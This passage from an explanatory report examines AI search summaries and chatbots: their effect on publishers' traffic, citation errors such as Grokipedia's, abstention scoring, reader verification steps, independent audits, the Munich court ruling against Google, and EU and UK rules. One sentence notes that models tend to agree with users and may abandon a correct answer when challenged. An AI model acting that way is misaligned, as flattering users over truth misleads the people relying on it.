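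*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) examined job advertisements at 30 newspaper publishers and found that the share for editorial and content jobs rose after ChatGPT's release. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots but provides almost no evidence about AI summaries, because the main analysis ends in May 2024. Job advertisements are also only an indirect measure of what newspapers publish. None of these studies measures how much original reporting or fact-checking gets done, so the claim that AI answers have already reduced it is unproven.

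*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models the rest of the loop mathematically. In the model, traffic pays for writing, AI answers take the traffic away, and the best publishers, which have other ways to earn money, withdraw their pages from AI systems. There is some evidence of the last step, as about a quarter of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about a tenth of the top million. The model makes the loop plausible, but nobody has yet observed all of it.

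### Competition inquiries

Publishers that object to AI summaries have little bargaining power, because Google controls most of the search market and they need to appear in its results. In June 2025 three campaign groups, including the Independent Publishers Alliance, complained to the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Penske Media sued Google in the United States that September, alleging that Google forces publishers to supply material for its AI products while reducing the traffic they depend on.

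The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google broke EU competition rules by using publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI without paying fairly or giving publishers and creators a workable way to refuse. The UK authority has proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews.

Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out would bring the traffic back. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write the summary from other sites, and people who read it will still click less, so the newspaper loses its link in the summary and gains nothing. Opting out would help only if so many good sources withdrew that Google could no longer write a useful summary, and each would have to take the risk without knowing whether the others would withdraw too.

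Blocking AI crawlers offers a partial test. Zhao and Berman found that about three-quarters of the top publishers began blocking them from mid-2023 onward, and that weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a publisher did so. A panel of human readers showed a similar but less certain fall, so the loss of crawler visits probably doesn't explain all of it. If the better publishers block AI systems anyway, readers of AI answers will get more of their facts from the sites that don't.

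### AI-written pages as sources

AI answers can also make the web pages that chatbots draw on less reliable. When a chatbot's mistake ends up on a web page, another chatbot can retrieve that page and cite it as a source. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* cites estimates that a growing share of the text in new Wikipedia articles is AI-generated. Wikipedia's editors can at least find and remove this text.

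Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, which Elon Musk launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. It opened with 885,279 entries, some of them under the same Creative Commons licence that Wikipedia uses. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the entries without that licence with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. Grokipedia's were 3.2 times as likely to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", and 13 times as likely to cite one that they have blacklisted. Musk disputes these standards, which are Wikipedia's own. Errors on Grokipedia are also harder to trace, because readers can suggest changes but can't see what anyone has changed.

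PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist cites a source for her father's death, but the source doesn't mention his death. If a chatbot repeated the statement and linked to Grokipedia, a careful reader would open the link, find the same statement and conclude that the answer was supported. An audit that compares claims with cited pages would pass it too. Only someone who also checked Grokipedia's source would find that it doesn't mention the death.

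PolitiFact doesn't report that any chatbot has repeated this statement. However, The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* found Grokipedia among the sources of ChatGPT, Gemini, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, though it was still a minor source overall. Taha Yasseri, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that citing Grokipedia risks reinforcing its errors.

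The old 15% estimate of Wikipedia's losses shows that a figure can look better confirmed than it is even without AI. It came from a single study by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. Xu and colleagues quoted it as evidence of harm to publishers, and *When Search Eats the Web* used it to justify one of the assumptions in its model. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan then revised their estimate to about 5%. Someone who searches for the answer today can find several papers that give 15%, all relying on the original estimate, and one that gives 5%. An AI system that goes with the majority will choose the outdated figure.

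### One answer for many people

AI answers could also make people's mistakes more alike. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people each look up the same 100 facts. If they all read different pages and 5% of them pick up an error on each fact, about 50 people get each fact wrong. If they all read the same AI summaries instead, and five of the 100 summaries are wrong, all 1,000 people get those five facts wrong and the other 95 right. Both cases produce about 5,000 errors. But in the first case, almost anyone else who looked up the fact can correct a person who is wrong, while in the second, everyone else who looked it up has read the same error.

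Real products fall somewhere between the two, because different chatbots can give conflicting answers, and so can the same chatbot at different times. But some mistakes hardly vary. GPT-5.1, for example, gave the same wrong answers to two physics questions every time. Apparently nobody has measured whether the public's false beliefs have become more uniform since AI summaries arrived.

A shared source should also make corrections more effective. Full Fact's trial compared answers to questions asked before and after its fact-checks, and a single article was sometimes enough to correct several models. Without AI, the article would have had to reach each reader separately. But this helps only people who ask after the correction. A search engine doesn't notify people who have already read a wrong summary, and a chatbot that answers without searching may keep giving the old answer until its developer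 trains a new model.

### Whether ordinary search was better

Search pages have never been fair to every source, though much of the criticism of AI summaries compares them with a page that is. Google has always decided which links to put first, and most people look no further than the first few. Ordinary results also rely heavily on a few sites. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, five sites supplied 39% of all the links on first pages of results, but only 20% of the citations in AI Overviews.

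The summaries' sources also scored better for credibility on average, though an earlier study of different searches found the opposite. About 28% of the citations went to sites that didn't appear on the first page. These scored slightly higher than the other cited sites (0.76 against 0.72), and only 3% were social media or video pages, compared with 19% of the rest. So a summary may cite a small specialist site that doesn't rank on the first page, though the site probably won't get many visitors from it, since few people click on the links in summaries.

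Publishers have also been wrong about this kind of threat before. They long complained that Google News, which lists headlines from many outlets, was taking their readers. But when it became unavailable in Spain, traffic to Spanish news sites fell, according to studies that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite. Readers had been using the headlines to find stories. Unlike a list of headlines, an AI Overview often gives people the information they would have opened the story for, and so far the experiment and the Wikipedia estimates both point to a loss of visits.

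## Reducing errors and the harm they do

Removing AI answers would still leave some people misinformed, since ordinary search pages mislead readers too. Developers can prevent some wrong answers before anyone sees them, and readers can catch others. Outside testers and courts usually act only after an error has reached someone. Most of these measures take time or reduce the number of correct answers, and the evidence for them is uneven.

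### Searching first and abstaining more

Web search is the best-supported way to reduce errors. In the Stanford researchers' test on same-day BBC stories, turning search off cut accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. But search also leads models to unreliable pages. In the propaganda test by NPR and NewsGuard, Claude's answers cited state-aligned sites more often when they failed to debunk a false story than when they succeeded. The sites may not have caused the failures, because the stories Claude got wrong may have had fewer good sources.

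If a search finds nothing useful, the model can guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models exactly when a guess is worthwhile. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold stated in the question. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

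points by giving it. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points.

Tests that report only accuracy in effect set the confidence threshold *t* at zero, so a guess can only help the score. The net score that Artificial Analysis uses deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which puts *t* at 0.5. Google's Gemma 3 27B kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%, as if a wrong answer lost it only 0.64 points. A threshold that low might be fine for trivia, but if a wrong voter registration deadline does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, a chatbot should give a deadline only when it is more than 95% sure.

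The same arithmetic shows when a safeguard is worthwhile. When Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed, wrong answers fell by about 19 percentage points and right ones by 10. That is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point, though generating every answer twice roughly doubles the computation. The trade-off was worse when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model to abstain on mathematics problems. Assuming the model attempted every problem before this training, it lost nearly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided, which is barely worthwhile even at *t* = 0.75.

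Stating the penalty in the prompt is less dependable, since it made models more cautious in one study but had little effect in another. Developers probably have to change how they train models. They have a commercial reason to hesitate, because someone who gets "I don't know" may try a rival's chatbot. Nobody has yet shown that stricter benchmarks would overcome this reluctance.

### Showing uncertainty and adding warnings

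A chatbot can also answer and indicate how sure it is, which seems to work best when the warning applies to a particular claim. In the car-buying experiment, highlighting the measurements the model was unsure about roughly doubled the share of correct choices on the difficult pair. Hedging everything is less useful. It protected the statistics learners from some wrong answers but didn't reliably help them learn.

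A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is even less help in judging an answer, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers on 52 people, most of them young, highly educated and comfortable with technology, and concluded that they did little even for this group. The evidence is weak because participants rated their own trust on a five-point scale and nobody checked whether they had read the disclaimers. The paper recommends comparing fixed disclaimers with warnings about specific claims, and testing whether people stop noticing disclaimers they see often.

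### Withholding AI summaries

Google already shows few AI Overviews for political searches. People whose browser extension hid every AI Overview were about as satisfied with Google as everyone else, so withholding the summaries seems to do users little harm. How much it helps depends on what remains on the page. In NPR's test, 15% of search pages contained nothing that challenged the false story, so withholding a summary could sometimes leave users with the rumour and no correction.

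Search engines can also let users decide whether to see AI summaries. DuckDuckGo lets users turn them off or choose how often they appear, and Microsoft told NPR that it was testing browser plugins for opting out of Bing's. Google offers no opt-out. Opt-outs mostly help people who already distrust the summaries, who are probably the least likely to believe a wrong one.

Deciding which topics are too sensitive for a summary is harder. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared a week of search results from January 2026 on two conspiracy theories. The "chemtrails" theory, which dates from the 1990s, holds that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The newer theory holds that "15-minute cities", a planning idea that puts daily needs close to home, are a plot to monitor residents.

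AI Overviews rarely mentioned the chemtrails theory, but 12.5% of those about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. A search for "15 minute city segregation" was more likely to bring up the conspiracy theory than a search for the plain term.

Kasianenko and colleagues conclude that Google can build effective safeguards and should extend them to newer conspiracy theories. Google demoted pages promoting chemtrails after researchers criticised it in 2015. However, people have also been debunking chemtrails for decades, so a search finds more reliable pages about them. Comparing chemtrails with newer theories can't separate this from the effect of Google's safeguards. Any list of sensitive topics will also lag behind new rumours, which have the fewest reliable pages.

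### Checking an answer before relying on it

Suppose that a woman in Shropshire keeps a few hens and, in early June 2025, wants to know whether bird flu rules affect her. ChatGPT gave the BBC a wrong answer on this subject at about that time. According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide that the BBC and the EBU published after their audit, ChatGPT named Shropshire and parts of Dorset as places with prevention zones where people had to keep poultry indoors. In fact, the prevention zone covered all of England, Scotland and Wales, and Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors. The hen owner could have caught the mistake as follows:

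1. **Ask neutrally, and give the place and date.** "What bird flu rules apply to hens in Shropshire in June 2025?" is better than "Why do I have to keep my hens indoors?", which assumes that she does.
2. **Ask the chatbot to look at the evidence again.** Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy expert, suggests telling it to look at the evidence and the sources and then summarise them.
3. **Open the source and find the claim.** ChatGPT cited a BBC article, but the article did not contain the claim.
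4. **Check the source's date and the place it covers.** Rules like these can change within weeks, so a page that was accurate in winter, or for another county, could be wrong for her.
5. **Compare an independent source.** The government's own bird flu page is the obvious choice. Another site that repeats the first article would add nothing.

Wording questions neutrally has the most evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from tests of models rather than people. In the tests with invented names, small models treated an invented thing as real about twice as often when the question assumed it existed. The car-buying experiment indirectly supports checking an independent source, since people using ordinary search did much better than those using the AI tool on the pair of cars that the tool often got wrong.

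Caulfield's advice is untested and based on his own experience. He told NPR that the second response is usually better and that asking for it is "almost always worth doing". Asking again can't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. Since models tend to agree with their users, asking for the evidence is probably safer than saying that the answer looks wrong, which could lead a model to change a correct answer. The steps of opening the source and checking its date and place are based on the kinds of errors that audits have found. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who take these steps, or all five together, end up with fewer false beliefs.

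The procedure takes several minutes, which may be longer than an ordinary search. It makes sense for answers that someone will act on or share. For a deadline or a benefit rule, going directly to the official page is quicker and probably just as safe.

### Training students and teachers

Even short training can change how students use a chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that middle-school pupils who attended a two-hour workshop managed a chatbot better during a science task than a control group, whose members struggled to choose effective prompts and challenge unsatisfactory answers. The study is more convincing than most tests of such training because it recorded what pupils did, not what they said they would do. But it measured only short-term effects, and better questions do not necessarily lead to fewer false beliefs.

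Training teachers is a further problem because they may build chatbots that other people use. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed 87 university and college educators through an online course in which they designed and tested chatbots for their own work. The educators more often specified what a chatbot should do than what it should not. They tested routine questions but seldom revised the chatbot and retested it.

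The educators made roughly 215 chatbots, 36 of which reached real users. Some users tried to trick or misuse the chatbots, and the educators' tests had not covered 74% of those attempts. A teacher who tests a class chatbot only with questions a cooperative student would ask may therefore think it is more reliable than it is.

### The BBC and EBU toolkit

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* turns the broadcasters' audit into teaching material. Its four criteria for an answer are whether the information is correct, whether it includes the context people need, whether it separates opinion from fact, and whether it is clear about its sources. The toolkit also describes 38 ways chatbots fail, 14 of which concern sourcing, and gives a definition and a real example for most of the 38.

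The examples are the most useful part because many of the errors are easy to miss. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately reported a CBC article from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024. ChatGPT told the BBC that there had been only seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe, when seven was the figure for the UK alone. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

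The BBC and the EBU wrote the toolkit for AI companies, newsrooms, researchers and interested members of the public, and they suggest using it to train journalists and teach AI literacy. A teacher could give a class the NATO answer with its source and ask what went wrong. An editor could have reporters apply the four questions, which are easier to remember than the 38 categories, to any AI answer they want to use.

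The toolkit doesn't show how common each failure is, and its examples come from mid-2025 chatbots. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who use it catch more errors. In the experiment with the deliberately unreliable assistant, people became warier once they saw the correct answers. In a class exercise, teachers should therefore probably include accurate answers as well as faulty ones, and tell students which were which.

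### Independent audits and the access they need

A one-off test goes out of date as soon as a developer changes the model. Full Fact is trying to avoid this by testing daily and publishing a series of reports over a year. Daily repetition makes it easier to tell lasting changes from chance variation. The charity also publishes its questions and reference answers, so companies can challenge individual grades. But it grades answers by hand, which limits how many questions it can cover.

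Companies have disputed many of the audits, and outsiders often can't check the objections because the companies hold the relevant data.

| Objection | Raised by | Access that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The test used the developer interface, not the app | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Permission to run automated tests in the app itself |
| The questions are unlike normal use | Google | A random sample of real questions and answers |
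| A summary may combine several pages and searches | Google | Records of the searches run and the pages retrieved |
| The product has since improved | Google, Microsoft | Dated records of each version and its answers |

The random sample would probably help most. If auditors graded 10,000 real answers and found 2% wrong, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.7% to 2.3%, not counting any grading mistakes. Without such a sample, estimates of wrong AI Overviews range from 38 million to 826 million a day. The main difficulty is privacy, since people's searches can reveal their illnesses and debts. Auditors might have to work inside the company's systems, with personal details removed.

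Full Fact notes with approval that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there is wide support for letting outside auditors inspect AI companies' systems. He was talking about auditors who verify that AI systems are safe, and their audits wouldn't necessarily require companies to share a sample of everyday answers.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews linked two Munich publishing companies to scams after mixing them up with other businesses. When someone typed one company's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. One of its cited sources, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

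The companies complained on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. A similar summary appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May, Munich's regional court granted a temporary injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

In LG München I (2026), the court treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement. German law normally protects search engines from direct liability for the pages they list, because search engines can't check the whole web and people could hardly use the web without them. The court held that neither reason applies here, because Google can compare a summary with its sources and people can navigate the web without summaries. The AI Overview also used its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

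Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is still liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It added that nothing in the summary suggested it was unreliable, and that the summary would be much less useful if people had to check every link. People very rarely click the links inside AI Overviews, which supports the court's reasoning.

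The ruling may not last. Google said in June that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court sided with Google in a trademark case about summaries that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The court held that users see such a summary as a search format, not as Google's own advertising.

Lawyers disagree about whether the two decisions conflict. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, finds that the courts took markedly different views of a search engine's role, and it prefers the Berlin court's view. *KI Flash* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the decisions can be reconciled because the perfume summaries largely stayed within the search results, while the Munich summaries went beyond them. The second reading fits the facts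 better, since the Munich court put particular weight on claims that appeared in none of the sources.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists three more German decisions that are broadly in line with Munich's, one of them about a claim invented by a chatbot. In another, the court in Hamm allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may soon have to consider the issue.

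Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that if higher courts agree with the Munich court, Google might withdraw AI Overviews in Germany, and some chatbot companies might leave the country altogether because answers are their whole product. Such withdrawals seem unlikely if companies only have to act after a complaint. The court considered this limit but did not need to decide on it because Google had already received a complaint. It did hold that after a complaint Google must compare the summary with its sources, even if the violation isn't obvious. Google could automate much of this work, as Xu and colleagues did in their audit. Companies would face a much greater risk if they were also liable for false claims that nobody had reported.

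Even a final ruling along these lines would protect only the people and companies that an answer defames. Readers who were misinformed, such as someone given the wrong name for the Pope, would have no claim.

### What EU and UK rules require

Neither the EU's rules for large online services nor the UK's new rules for Google set a maximum error rate for AI answers. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, but it didn't apply in the Munich case because the claimants were companies. The court also found that the EU's AI Act gave them only the right to complain to a regulator.

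The EU's Digital Services Act takes a different, risk-based approach. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the act. OpenAI could therefore be fined for failing to meet stricter duties, such as removing illegal content, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Most wrong answers are not illegal, so the other duties matter more here. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to areas such as elections, public debate and public health, and pay for independent audits.

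OpenAI will also have to give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study whether AI Overviews take clicks from news sites. Researchers could also use this right to request a sample that would show how often everyday answers are wrong. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover, because the classification rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million EU users, and many conversations never involve a search.

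The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has made its proposal on AI Overviews binding. Google had until 3 December 2026 to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI search features without ranking those pages lower in ordinary results, and has three more months to offer this control for individual pages. According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must also take reasonable steps to credit publishers accurately. It must publish how it monitors the accuracy of those credits, how it approaches factuality, and how publishers can report mistakes.

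Google must therefore explain how it tries to get facts right, but the rule doesn't require it to publish how often it gets them wrong. The opt-out could even make summaries less accurate if the most reliable publishers use it. The CMA says it is monitoring AI in Google's search and may take further action.
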